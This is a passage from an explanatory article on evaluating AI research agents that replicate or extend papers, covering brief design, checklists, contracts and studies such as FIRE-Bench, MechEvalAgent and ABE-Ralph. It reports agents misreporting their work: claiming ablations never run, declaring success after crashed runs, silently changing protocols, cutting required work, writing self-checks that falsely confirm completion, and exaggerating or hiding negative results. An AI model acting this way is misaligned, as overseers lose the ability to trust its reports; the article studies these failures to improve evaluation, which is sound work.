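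*FIRE-Bench* withholds both the hypothesis and the method. Wang and colleagues used a language model to represent each paper as a tree, with the broad research question at the top, narrower questions below it and individual experiments at the bottom. For each task, they picked an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and gave the agent the question one level above it in the tree, along with the datasets and evaluation criteria.

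In runs from August 2025, the four agents' average scores ranged from 31.9 to 46.7 out of 100. The team traced every false or missing claim to the stage where the error began. For each agent, most errors came from planning the research or drawing conclusions rather than from writing or running code.

One task was to study racial bias in a language model's medical predictions. The original researchers removed every indication of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single racial label and changed nothing else, so any change in the predictions had to come from the label. The agents skipped the first step and inserted labels into notes that still contained other clues about race. Two of the four agents scored zero in every run, and none averaged above 34.2. If the brief had included the original design, the agents would only have had to implement it.

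Kon and colleagues found many more coding and software problems in EXP-Bench, where the agent gets an outline of the method. Missing parts of the implementation were the most common fault they reported, at 39.7%, compared with 16.1% for misclassified design variables. This fits the idea that withholding the method shifts the difficulty towards planning. But the two benchmarks used different papers and models, so the outline may not explain the whole difference.

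A question-only task can also penalise an agent for finding something true that the paper did not report. Wang and colleagues examined the claims their scoring marked as false and classified only 4.5–10.9% as plausible alternatives. Between 76% and 95% either contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. But contradicting the paper is not always an error, because a sound experiment on a different sample might give a different result.

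### One finding in three briefs

The *FIRE-Bench* task about long inputs shows how these choices affect a single finding, that accuracy is lowest when the relevant document is in the middle. A tester could turn this into three briefs:

1. **Hypothesis and method.** "Test the hypothesis that accuracy is lowest when the relevant document is in the middle. Use 20 documents. Put the relevant one at positions 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and keep everything else the same."
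2. **Method only.** "Use 20 documents. Put the relevant one at positions 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and keep everything else the same. Report the accuracy at each position and whether it changes."
3. **Question only.** "How does model accuracy depend on the position of relevant information in the context?" This is the wording that *FIRE-Bench* uses.

Suppose an agent tests only positions 1 and 20, finds high accuracy at both, and concludes that position doesn't matter. With either of the first two briefs, it has failed to follow instructions, but with the third it has designed a poor experiment without breaking any.

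Suppose the agent tests all five positions and gets accuracies of 71%, 70%, 72%, 70% and 71%, yet reports a clear dip in the middle. The conclusion is wrong under all three briefs, but the possible causes of the error depend on the brief.

| Brief | Tests only the first and last positions | Reports a dip that isn't in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and method | Broke an instruction | May have repeated the brief, recalled the paper or misread the results |
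| Method only | Broke an instruction | May have recalled the paper or misread the results |
| Question only | Designed a poor experiment | May have recalled the paper or misread the results |

The first brief leaves out the paper's accuracy figures but still suggests the answer, because the agent only needs to know that the middle is supposed to be worst. The third brief contains a weaker hint, since asking how accuracy depends on position implies that it does. Asking whether accuracy depends on position would be more neutral.

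Agents did well on the *FIRE-Bench* version, with a best average of 91.7. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the experiment's simplicity, but the finding is also famous, so memory may explain some of the success. Even here the results were erratic. An agent using o4-mini averaged 57.0 over its three runs, with a standard deviation of 40.5.

### Fixing the method without suggesting the answer

The benchmarks do not fall on a single scale from more disclosure to less, because the method and the expected result can vary independently.

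| Design | Authors' code | Method | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Withheld | Full paper with clarifications | Shown, with numbers |
| AutoExperiment | Supplied, with functions missing | Full description | Numbers removed |
| Replica | Not supplied | Full paper | Shown, except for one figure |
| EXP-Bench | Supplied, with scripts missing | Outline | Withheld |
| Kohler and colleagues | Withheld | Detailed description | Withheld |
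| Bai and colleagues | Not supplied | Suggestions | Stated as a hypothesis |
| FIRE-Bench | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

A detailed method makes instruction following easier to judge because the evaluator can compare each step with what the agent did. Stating the expected result helps that comparison much less and gives the agent an answer to aim for. Kohler and colleagues give the agent precise instructions but have it calculate the answer. Their approach is therefore attractive when a tester wants to examine both instruction following and the evidence for the conclusion.

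This separation is harder in mechanistic interpretability, where the hypothesis often determines which experiment to run. An agent can't test whether certain attention heads suppress the repeated name in a "John and Mary" sentence unless the brief includes that hypothesis. If the tester leaves it out, the agent has to rediscover the hypothesis itself.

One solution is to give the agent rival hypotheses without revealing which one the paper supports. The brief could say that the model might predict "Mary" because "John" appears twice, or because it favors the name in a particular position. The agent could then swap the order of the names and see whether the prediction changes. It would still have a definite experiment to run, but it couldn't get the right answer just by agreeing with the brief.

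Evaluators can also run the same task with opposite hypotheses, keeping the method and data fixed. In the long-input example, half the runs could start from the claim that accuracy is lowest in the middle, and half from the claim that it is highest there. If the agent confirms whichever hypothesis it receives, the brief is determining its conclusions. ReplicatorBench guards against the same habit by including claims that failed to replicate. But if the agent reports the published finding under both hypotheses, it could be reading its results correctly or remembering the paper, and this test can't distinguish the two.

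## Checking that the agent ran the experiment it was asked to run

An agent can depart from its brief by planning the wrong experiment, or by planning the right one and then writing code that does something else. Bai and colleagues require a research record that includes a plan stating the goal, hypothesis, constraints and intended method. An evaluator can check for each mistake separately by comparing the brief with the plan, and then the plan with the code.

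Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, receives the agent's original prompt along with the record. It makes both comparisons by reading the files, without running any code.

### Comparing the brief, the plan and the code

Items TS1 to TS4 of the checklist cover whether the agent followed instructions, and CS2 covers whether the code matches the plan. In these items, "input" means the brief.

| Item | What a pass requires |
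|---|---|
| TS1 | "The goal described in the plan file matches the input stated goal" |
| TS2 | The same sentence as TS1 |
| TS3 | The method in the plan follows the direction intended in the brief and covers the required analyses |
| TS4 | For every circuit component the agent identifies, tests confirm that it behaves as the plan hypothesised |
| CS2 | A plan file exists, and the code reflects every step in the plan's "final version" |

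The repetition in TS2 looks like a printing error. Bai and colleagues probably meant this item to compare the hypothesis in the plan with the one in the brief, because their appendix describes checking whether the agent pursued the specified hypotheses, respected the constraints and followed the prescribed setup. As printed, no item makes that comparison directly, and none mentions the constraints.

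TS4 has a different problem, because whether the agent passes depends on how the experiment turns out. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain attention head suppresses the repeated name in a "John and Mary" sentence. The agent runs the right test and finds that the head does something else. If it still lists the head as part of the circuit, it fails TS4 despite having followed every instruction. A better item would require the agent to run a suitable test on each component, whatever the outcome.

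Agents passed the instruction-following items at relatively high rates on the replication tasks, as Bai and colleagues expected because the goals were well defined. Seven of the 30 projects (23.3%), ten of them human-written, failed CS2. One human-written repository, for a method of erasing concepts from language models, contained no code for two of the experiments in its paper. *MechEvalAgent* also describes an agent that claimed to have run ablation studies, which disable parts of a network to see what changes, although its code showed that it hadn't.

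An agent can pass CS2 and still reach an unsound conclusion. The agent that announced success on the "John and Mary" task with a circuit scoring −4.2% passed this item because it had carried out all five steps of its plan, but it failed the other four consistency items.

An agent can also pass CS2 without doing the experiment it first planned. The item refers to the final version of the plan, so the agent can delete a step that failed. TS3 should catch the deletion if the brief required that analysis, but none of the five items will catch it if the step was the agent's own idea. Every step in the plan must appear in the code, but the code can contain experiments that the plan leaves out, so an agent could try ten ways of choosing a circuit and keep only the most successful one in its plan. A step can also be present in name only, like the validation code Tan describes, which just checked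 whether each component was on a list.

A dated copy of the first plan would expose deleted steps. ReplicatorBench gets one by making agents preregister their analysis.

### Turning the brief into constraints

If the plan is ordinary prose, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a match. Yu, Xu and colleagues (*Beyond Execution*, 2026) tried to make the comparison more mechanical. Their system, ABE-Ralph, guides an agent through reproducing a machine-learning paper and then audits the result. It works from a contract, a structured file that lists what the experiment must contain. The contract can include three kinds of constraint, which would also suit a brief for the "John and Mary" task.

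| Constraint | What it fixes | Example from Yu and colleagues | Possible version for "John and Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Components the code must contain | The decoder and skip connections of U-Net, a network that outlines objects in images | A function that replaces the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages |
| Procedural | Data, training and settings | A minimum number of training examples | GPT-2 small and at least 10,000 sentences |
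| Evaluative | The metric, its direction and the claim | F1, a measure of accuracy, where higher is better | The share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit keeps, where closer to 100% is better |

One of the contracts covers Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a 2020 method that finds relevant passages by comparing numerical representations of a question and each passage. The claim is that DPR beats BM25, an older method that matches keywords. The contract names two sets of questions and gives expected values for three metrics. For example, DPR should find a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for about 78% of questions, and the contract accepts anything from 73% to 80%. DPR must also beat BM25 on all three metrics. The agent has 18 hours on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

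But this contract leaves out some of the constraints that ABE-Ralph is supposed to enforce. It lists no required components and no minimum amount of training data. It also allows fewer passes through the data than in the original study, with no lower limit.

Such limits matter most when a run fails. Yu and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that runs out of memory while processing 256 × 256 pixel images. It could shrink them to 64 × 64, one-sixteenth of the pixels. The code would then run, but the experiment would no longer show how the method performs at the original resolution. ABE-Ralph forbids this change and lets the agent process fewer images at a time instead.

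Suppose the original study trained its network on batches of 32 images. For each batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which determines how to adjust the network's weights. The agent can load 16 images, calculate their average gradient and store it, then do the same for the other 16. If *g*₁ is the gradient for the first image, and so on, then

(*g*₁ + … + *g*₃₂)/32 = ½[(*g*₁ + … + *g*₁₆)/16 + (*g*₁₇ + … + *g*₃₂)/16].

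Averaging the two halves therefore gives the same update as the full batch, with far less memory. This technique is called gradient accumulation.

The equation holds only if each image's gradient doesn't depend on which other images are in memory. SimCLR, one of the methods Yu and colleagues had their system reproduce, doesn't meet this condition. It learns by matching two altered copies of the same image and telling them apart from the rest of the batch. A smaller batch gives it fewer images to compare against, so a contract for SimCLR should fix the batch size too. The agent should report a smaller batch even when it is harmless, because Yu and colleagues count an unreported cut in batch size as a silent change of protocol.

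### Three tests that must all pass

After the run, ABE-Ralph applies a quantitative, a qualitative and a structural test. Each gives a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The quantitative test compares the agent's numbers with the published ones. Let *m*ₜ be the score of the method being reproduced and *m*_b the score of the baseline it should beat, with asterisks marking the published values. A pass requires

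sign(*m*ₜ − *m*_b) = sign(*m*ₜ* − *m*_b*) and |*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ*| / |*m*ₜ*| ≤ ε.

The same method must win as in the paper, and its score must be close to the published one. The DPR contract sets the tolerance ε at 0.05. If the agent's top-20 scores were 0.76 for DPR and 0.60 for BM25, the run would pass on this metric, because DPR would still win and its score would be 2.6% below the expected 0.78.

In the qualitative test, a language model judges whether the code's logic, the logs and the results fit the paper's claims. The test is meant to catch shortcuts such as typing the expected number into the code. The structural test maps which functions in the program call which others, and requires this map to be similar enough to that of the original method. Every required component must also be present. The verdict is the product of the three scores,

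*V* = *V*_quant × *V*_qual × *V*_struct,

so a single failure makes it zero.

This rule makes sense for reproducing a result that the tester already knows is right. In a replication task, however, it can fail an agent for disagreeing with the published finding even if the agent ran the right experiment. For example, an agent that ran exactly the experiment in the DPR contract and found that BM25 did better would fail, because the contract lists that outcome as a failure. To assess instruction following, a tester should leave the quantitative test out of the verdict and report its result separately.

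The pseudocode in the appendix is also much weaker than these formulas. Its quantitative test only checks whether the results file contains the names of the datasets and the method, and the outcome doesn't affect the final verdict. Its structural test searches the main program for the required components, so a component that has the right name but does nothing might pass. In the qualitative test, the language model is given the claims and the agent's report, but not the code or logs, so an agent could hide a change by leaving it out of the report.

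### What went wrong in 30 runs

Yu and colleagues had ABE-Ralph reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods. They report a "robust execution rate" of 93% but judged only 13 runs clean. The other 17 had at least one of five types of failure.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The results for LED, a model that summarises long documents, left out a main dataset of long documents |
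| Silent change of protocol | 6 | All nine runs of PPO, a method for learning by trial and error, crashed on simulated robots, but the report claimed success there on the basis of a simpler pole-balancing task |
| Method replaced | 5 | RAG writes answers using documents it retrieves, but the agent replaced the part that writes with a text lookup |
| Too small for the claimed advantage to appear | 4 | The Vision Transformer lost to older image networks because the agent trained it from scratch on a small dataset |
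| Misnamed outputs | 2 | The results for GraphSAGE, a method for data with links between items, used "acc" instead of "accuracy", so the checker missed them |

Yu and colleagues call all five types "methodological hallucinations". The term fits the PPO report, in which the agent claimed a success it hadn't achieved. It hardly fits a misnamed output, which a person could easily understand and a more flexible checker would accept. An incomplete experiment isn't a hallucination either if the agent states in its report what is missing.

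Experiments that are too small may be the hardest to catch, because the code can be correct. The claim about the Vision Transformer assumed pretraining on a very large dataset. Without it, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, but that result gave no reason to doubt the paper. The brief can state the smallest scale at which the claim should hold and ask the agent to report results from anything smaller as inconclusive.

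Some of the labels are doubtful. A run of the image generator Improved DDPM counts as a replaced method because unstable training eliminated the expected improvement, but that sounds more like a failure to replicate. The main text and the appendix also describe some cases differently. In the appendix, the RAG system still generates text but answers from memory when retrieval fails. DPR is an example of misnamed outputs in the main text but a clean run in the appendix. The software assigns failure types by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "substituted", so it could easily confuse an agent that admits a change with one that hides it.

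To measure how much each test contributes, Yu and colleagues took the instructions related to one test at a time out of the agent's prompts, according to the appendix. The average overall score was 44.2 out of 100 with all three tests. It fell by 0.7 points without the instructions related to the quantitative test, 1.6 without those for the structural test and 5.5 without those for the qualitative test. The team concludes that checking the numbers offers little protection, because agents can reach plausible numbers through shortcuts. But the drops reflect how much the instructions helped the agent, not how many departures each test caught.

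The team also compared ABE-Ralph with other systems that had the same constraints in their prompts. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8, ahead of Claude Code at 51.0. A fifth of the score depends on how well the agent organised its files. The score doesn't include a separate rating of how closely the work followed the original method, on which ABE-Ralph also led, by 90 to 78. An independent evaluation would be more convincing, because the team designed the system, the failure types and the scoring.

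### Cutting the work without permission

Yu and colleagues attribute many of the incomplete runs to limits on memory and time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set no time limit in *Into the Unknown*, and agents still left out required work. Their benchmark gives an agent a scientific paper with its code and data, plus a direction for follow-up research proposed by one of the original scientists. The agent has to do the research and write a new paper. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these tasks. Tasks that needed graphics processors got eight H200 chips, and the agents had up to five rounds to revisit and improve their work.

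Nobody has published the answers to these tasks, so they aren't replications. But their briefs are unusually detailed, specifying what to keep fixed, what the agent may choose, which files it must submit and what would count as success. This detail makes it easy to see when an agent departs from its brief.

Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions. In 21 of them, the agent had, without permission, run fewer experiments, made an easier comparison or pursued a narrower goal than its brief required. They acknowledge that such changes can be reasonable in research, but an agent that makes them hasn't followed the direction in its brief. Agents have also ignored explicit rules in research runs lasting six days.

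In 58 of the 64 submissions, the agents were too lenient when they checked their own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but the program took its list from the launch script. It reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The launch script and the logs both left out these four runs, so an evaluator needed the original plan to see that they were missing.

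An AI judge graded all 135 submissions, and none met every condition. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, and 68 contained false claims that some work was complete. Required files or records were inadequate in 128. These included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, which an evaluator needs to detect later changes.

The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in all 15 of Claude Fable 5's submissions, in five of Claude Opus 5.5's, and in none of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra also passed the full integrity check, which covers fabrication and unverifiable claims, on 11 of its 15 papers. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of the original scientists, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a submission had met its research goal. That comparison included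 no papers by GPT-6 Astra, and the scientists were not asked whether the papers matched their code.

### Disclosed and silent departures

Some departures from the assigned experiment are sensible. If a dataset is no longer available, a careful researcher uses another and explains why. An evaluator should therefore check whether the agent reported the change, whether the logs support the reason it gave, and whether its conclusion covers only the experiment it ran.

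In the Chicago study, the agent that studied acronyms failed on the first of these. It reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, but didn't mention that its code used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The shortcut made the circuit look slightly worse, so the agent gained nothing by not disclosing it, but a reader would still have misunderstood what the number measured. The human evaluator missed the shortcut, although it was visible in a single line of code.

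In another project, on how a model represents uncertainty, the human evaluator criticised the agent for switching to GPT-2 medium without justification. MechEvalAgent read the code and found that the switch happened only if the first model failed to load. Bai and colleagues consider MechEvalAgent's assessment more accurate. The agent should still have explained the switch in its report, because a reason that appears only in the code is easy to miss.

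Agents can also openly report that they fell short. In one of the tasks set by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one when trained on 80% of the data but lost to it when trained on the full dataset. The method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three new materials. After many attempts to improve it, the agent wrote a paper that reported these limitations. Lee and colleagues class this as giving up too early, because the agent had not met the goals in its brief. In a replication task, the agent would be right to report such a result.

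Some changes are unacceptable even if the agent discloses them. Suppose the "John and Mary" brief requires 10,000 sentences, and the agent uses 1,000 and says so. Its estimate of the average logit difference will be about three times less precise, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences. But it will still measure the right quantity. Switching to GPT-2 medium would defeat the purpose of the task even if the agent reported it. The evaluator should record whether the agent disclosed the change and whether the experiment still tests the hypothesis.

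The brief can make disclosure more likely. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which uses a set of 100 research tasks, requires agents to keep a log as they work, including what failed and what they decided against. They may not reconstruct the log afterwards, when they could easily omit an abandoned experiment or invent a better reason for abandoning it. They must also state at the start what result would show that their hypothesis is wrong.

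The agent writes such a log itself, so the evaluator has to compare it with the first plan and the saved outputs. Claude Fable 5 could have honestly logged 41 completed runs without noticing that it had left out four.

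## Checking that the results support the conclusion

An agent can run exactly the experiment in its brief and report a conclusion that the results don't support. To catch this, an evaluator has to compare the claims in the report with the numbers in the research record. Bai and colleagues use four checklist items for this comparison.

| Item | What a pass requires | Failures among the 30 projects |
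|---|---|---|
| CS1 | Every conclusion that can be checked matches the results recorded in the notebook | 1 |
| CS3 | The reported effects are clearly more than trivial, compared with the baseline or with normal variation | 2 |
| CS4 | The agent justifies every key design choice and intermediate conclusion | 7 |
| CS5 | The main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and the report explains what variation they cover | 24 |

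The study's text gives no count for CS1, but the count follows from the average failure rate of 27.3% across the five consistency items.

### What each item catches and misses

CS1 catches numbers that change between the notebook and the report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent that removed half the connections from a small neural network and reported that the network's energy use had fallen to about 596 picojoules. The saved results gave 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. The agent had halved the figure in its report because it assumed the computer would skip the missing connections.

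An outsider can make this comparison only if the saved results are available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

A number can also match the notebook but mean something different from what the report claims. In the Chicago study's project on multilingual instructions, the agent gave a neuron a support value of +0.13, apparently for the whole task, but the value came from translation alone. A human evaluator noticed this, but MechEvalAgent didn't.

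CS3 catches conclusions that rest on tiny changes, but a large change can also be meaningless if the baseline is poor. One agent in the AutoResearch study reported a 9.8-fold improvement in detecting objects in images. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15 on a scale where a usable detector needs well over 0.5, so neither version worked. CS3 is also a poor test of negative results, because an agent that correctly finds no effect has no large effect to report, and an evaluator applying CS3 literally could fail it. CS3 would work better if it required the size of the effect to match the strength of the claim.

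CS4 covers two very different faults: failing to explain why a threshold was chosen, and drawing a main conclusion that contradicts the evidence. Readers therefore can't tell from the seven failures how many conclusions were unsupported. An evaluator who checks only that the agent gave a justification might also accept one that is fluent but wrong.

Item CS5 failed in all ten replication tasks and all ten open-ended tasks, compared with four of the ten human-written projects. Because every replication failed it, the item can't distinguish good replications from bad ones. It still identifies a real weakness, which a brief could address by requiring a confidence interval for each main result.

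Agents can meet that requirement without learning anything about their uncertainty. In the AutoResearch study, an agent compared 17 ratings that different providers gave to five companies. Some pairs of providers had only two companies in common, and the agent reported correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for them. Any two points lie on a straight line, so such a correlation doesn't show whether the providers agree. The agent then calculated a 95% confidence interval that looked precise but was based on only five companies.

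### The circuit that scored −4.2%

The agent on the "John and Mary" task wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% in the agent's own test.

The test compares the circuit with the full model. The agent's code took the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names when only the circuit was working, then divided it by the full model's average:

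share kept = 100 × (circuit's average difference) / (full model's average difference).

Bai and colleagues give only the resulting percentage. The logits below are invented to match it, using the average difference of 3.56 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small.

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16.00 | 12.44 | 3.56 |
| Circuit alone | 13.00 | 13.15 | −0.15 |

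The share of the logit difference kept is 100 × (−0.15)/3.56, or −4.2%. The circuit makes "Mary" 0.86 times as probable as "John". A circuit that kept 87%, like the published one, would have a logit difference of about 3.1.

The −4.2% means that the circuit has lost all of the model's preference for "Mary" and has a slight preference against it. It does not mean that the circuit kept 95.8% of the model's performance.

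MechEvalAgent described this as "worse than random". If "random" means having no information about which name is correct, a random circuit should have an average difference of about zero, and −4.2% is only just below that. Suppose the agent tested 100 sentences and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error would be 1.5/√100 = 0.15, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.14, or about −12% to 4% of the full model's difference. The interval includes zero, so the agent couldn't tell whether the circuit really preferred the wrong name, though it could still rule out anything close to 87%.

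"Random" could also refer to a circuit made of randomly chosen heads. Bai and colleagues don't report a comparison with such circuits for this task. GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely, so some random circuits might well score below −4.2%. The evidence shows that the circuit failed to reproduce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that a random one would have done better.

The average could also hide a pattern. For example, a circuit might always copy the first name in the sentence. If its difference is 3.0 when "Mary" comes first and −3.3 when "John" does, the average over equal numbers of both is again −0.15. The circuit's output would depend strongly on name order, which is the wrong cue. Reporting the two kinds of sentence separately would reveal this.

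The score also doesn't prove that the agent picked the wrong heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues knocked out attention heads but left the MLP layers in place. When they did knock out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. An agent that removed the MLPs along with the unwanted heads could get a score near zero even if it kept the right 26 heads. The score also depends on what replaces a removed head's output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero instead of its average, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on that average.

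By following its plan, the agent had produced evidence against its own claim. Either the circuit or the test was wrong. The agent could have reported either problem, but neither would justify "strongly supports".

### Why the agent might have claimed success

Bai and colleagues mention memory only as a possibility, and the agent may equally have deferred to the hypothesis in its brief. Several other explanations fit the same report:

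- The agent leans towards good news whatever the topic. The overclaiming in the project on unanswerable questions fits this, because that agent had no published answer to remember and no hypothesis in its brief.
- The agent didn't understand its own test. *MechEvalAgent* reports that agents use words such as "ablation" and "causality" without knowing what the procedures involve, and Tan gives this as the reason for the empty validation check in a similar run. An agent that read −4.2% as a small loss would think that its circuit had done well.
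- The agent relied on other evidence. MechEvalAgent complained about arbitrary attention thresholds, which suggests that the agent chose heads partly by which words they put their weight on. Those patterns may have looked right, but a head can put its weight on "Mary" without affecting the prediction.
- The patching code had a bug. One of the study's replications had a "head-level activation patching mismatch", although Bai and colleagues don't say which.

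A bug could explain the score, but it wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the score or explained it away when making the claim. The other explanations could all be true at once. For example, an agent might remember the published circuit, see it confirmed in the brief and take a few plausible attention patterns as proof. The report alone isn't enough to tell which explanations are true, and separating the effect of memory from the others takes further experiments.

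### How often agents ignore their evidence

Agents also disregard results in fields other than interpretability. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) describes more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. It reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces (records of an agent's reasoning and actions during a run) and revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

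These percentages come from a much smaller sample than the headline number of runs. The appendix describes 626 traces, all from agents that wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled each message in a trace as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement and so on. Every reply from a tool counted as evidence. The model then drew links between the messages, for instance from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. Evidence with no link to anything that followed from it counted as ignored.

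One trace shows a serious case, in which an agent trying to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ asked a tool for possible structures. The tool returned 20 candidates, including the correct one. The agent then made an unrelated calculation and guessed structures one at a time, without using the list.

A trace counts toward the 68% even if the agent ignored only one tool reply. If an agent made 20 tool calls and had a 5% chance of ignoring each reply, it would have a 64% chance of ignoring at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 68% figure is therefore compatible with agents that use nearly all their evidence. An agent can also reasonably ignore some replies, such as a routine list of files. The share of traces with an ignored reply ranged from 60% on tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses to 82% on tasks that mostly involved carrying out a known procedure.

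The coding method could raise the figure further. Ríos-García and colleagues told Claude to leave out any link it was unsure of and showed it only 20 messages at a time. If an agent used a result 25 messages after getting it, Claude could have missed the connection.

A different caution applies to the 26% figure, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. A more useful measure is how often an agent kept a hypothesis that the evidence contradicted and didn't consider another. This happened in 23% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All three models are now old.

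Three experts checked Claude's coding of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of it, but reviewing labels and links that Claude had already made is a poor way to notice missing ones. The appendix also has inconsistent figures for how often the models revised a refuted hypothesis. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 41% of traces and GPT-4o in 21%, but the figures in the accompanying text are 4% and 1%.

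Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on this coding. They started agents partway through earlier runs, giving them the previous agent's reasoning and actions as their own. On two of the hypothesis-driven tasks, agents that inherited most of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. They rarely recovered once their reasoning had gone wrong. An agent replicating a paper could similarly get stuck if it decided early that the hypothesis was true.

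*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 tasks, and an AI judge inspected the code, logs and data as well as the reports. In 77.5% of the 800 runs, it found a conclusion that didn't follow from the method or results. In 78.1%, the agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative ones.

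The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was to notice a serious flaw and leave it in place. One agent compared two ways of forecasting a building's heating and cooling demand. It reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the neural network had barely trained and did little better than predicting the average every time. The agent pointed this out in its own review and called the finding "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with it. An evaluator who finds such an admission should check whether the agent changed its conclusion.

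These rates are far higher than the 7 failures in 30 for CS4. The AutoResearch tasks were more open, and their judge checked for 45 kinds of failure, where a single instance of any kind was enough to count. The judge agreed well with experts on the 50 runs they had also labelled (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The study doesn't report agreement for each type of failure, so the individual percentages could be less accurate than the overall kappa suggests.

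### Refuting a hypothesis with a bad experiment

Besides falsely confirming a hypothesis, an agent can reject one that its experiment didn't test fairly. An evaluator who worries only about agents agreeing with the paper may mistake this rejection for independent judgment.

One agent in the AutoResearch study, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, declared its hypothesis refuted because no model could detect slips with more than 85% accuracy. The agent had generated the data itself. In the first version of the data, the slips had an amplitude between 0.4 and 1.2, and accuracy reached 100%. The agent then reduced the amplitude to about 0.15 and added a lot of noise, and accuracy fell because these changes made the slips hard to see.

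The agent itself wrote that its synthetic data might be harder than real data and called this explanation plausible, but it then dismissed the explanation with arguments unrelated to the difficulty of the task. The study classifies this as confirmation bias. The agent had settled on "refuted" as its answer and defended it as another agent might defend a positive finding.

The "refuted" report would pass CS1, because its accuracy figures matched the results. It might also pass CS3 and CS5, since the drop from 100% was large and the agent could easily have added error bars. The fault was in the data, and finding it required the earlier version of the experiment.

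Another agent tested whether a model benefits from a mechanism that combines different types of data, such as text and sensor readings. It built a dataset in which a mathematical function limited how much the text could contribute. When the mechanism made little difference, the agent reported that the mechanism wasn't important. In its own review, the agent acknowledged that it might have built a dataset in which no model could gain much from combining the data, but it didn't change its conclusion.

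A broken program can also produce a false refutation. An agent rebuilt a method that estimates the body's internal time of day from gene activity and tested it on artificial data. The program predicted about 11:30 for every sample. An answer counted as correct if it was within two hours of the true time, so any fixed guess would be right for 4 of the 24 hours, or 16.7%, which was exactly the program's accuracy. The agent concluded that the method works only with special features of real biological data, and didn't look for a bug.

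### When a negative result is a good replication

A negative result counts against a hypothesis only if the experiment would have given a positive one had the hypothesis been true. Researchers check this with a positive control, a case where they already know the effect is present. The slip-detection agent could have run its models on real recordings with clear slips. It should also have set the amplitude and noise from real data before seeing the scores. An experiment that is too small may also miss a real effect.

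For the "John and Mary" task, an evaluator can put known cases through the agent's own test.

| Circuit to test | Expected share of the logit difference | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, with nothing knocked out | 100% | An error in the formula or the data |
| No attention heads, with all outputs replaced by averages | About 0% | The averages still contain information about the correct name |
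| The published 26 heads | About 87% | A mistake in how the agent knocks out the other components |
| Several random sets of 26 heads | Unknown in advance | (Supplies the missing meaning of "random") |

The agent can run every row except the third without seeing the published answer, and the evaluator can add the third afterwards. If the published heads also score about −4%, the agent's test is faulty. If they score 87%, the test works and the agent found the wrong circuit.

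Even then, the hypothesis could still be true, because a different small group of heads might work as it describes. A good report would say that the agent's proposed circuit failed and that the hypothesis remains open. The agent would need stronger evidence to cast doubt on the hypothesis itself, such as a test showing that the model still picks the right name when information about the repetition can't reach the end of the sentence.

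Stating in advance what would count as a failure helps only if the data could meet that standard. In the AutoResearch study, one agent argued that research combining three particular technologies was still an emerging field. It said it would reject this hypothesis only if more than half the papers in its collection combined all three. Its search terms were so narrow that only about 0.67% did, so the test could not have refuted the hypothesis whatever the state of the field.

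Finally, the results have to be precise enough to exclude the effect the paper reported. In the earlier example, an agent tests whether a language model overlooks information in the middle of a long input, and finds accuracies of about 70% at every position. With 1,000 questions per position, the standard error of each accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the samples are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two positions is about 4 points either way, which would rule out a dip of 10 points. With only 20 questions per position, the interval would be about 28 points either way, and the same flat results would be compatible with a large dip. The agent should then call the test inconclusive.

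## Running the experiment again

An evaluator who only reads a research record has to trust that the agent's code produced the numbers in it. Running the experiment again tests this. MechEvalAgent, the evaluator that Bai and colleagues built, does so in four steps:

1. **Run the code.** MechEvalAgent copies the blocks of code from the agent's notebook, runs them and judges each one (items C1 to C4).
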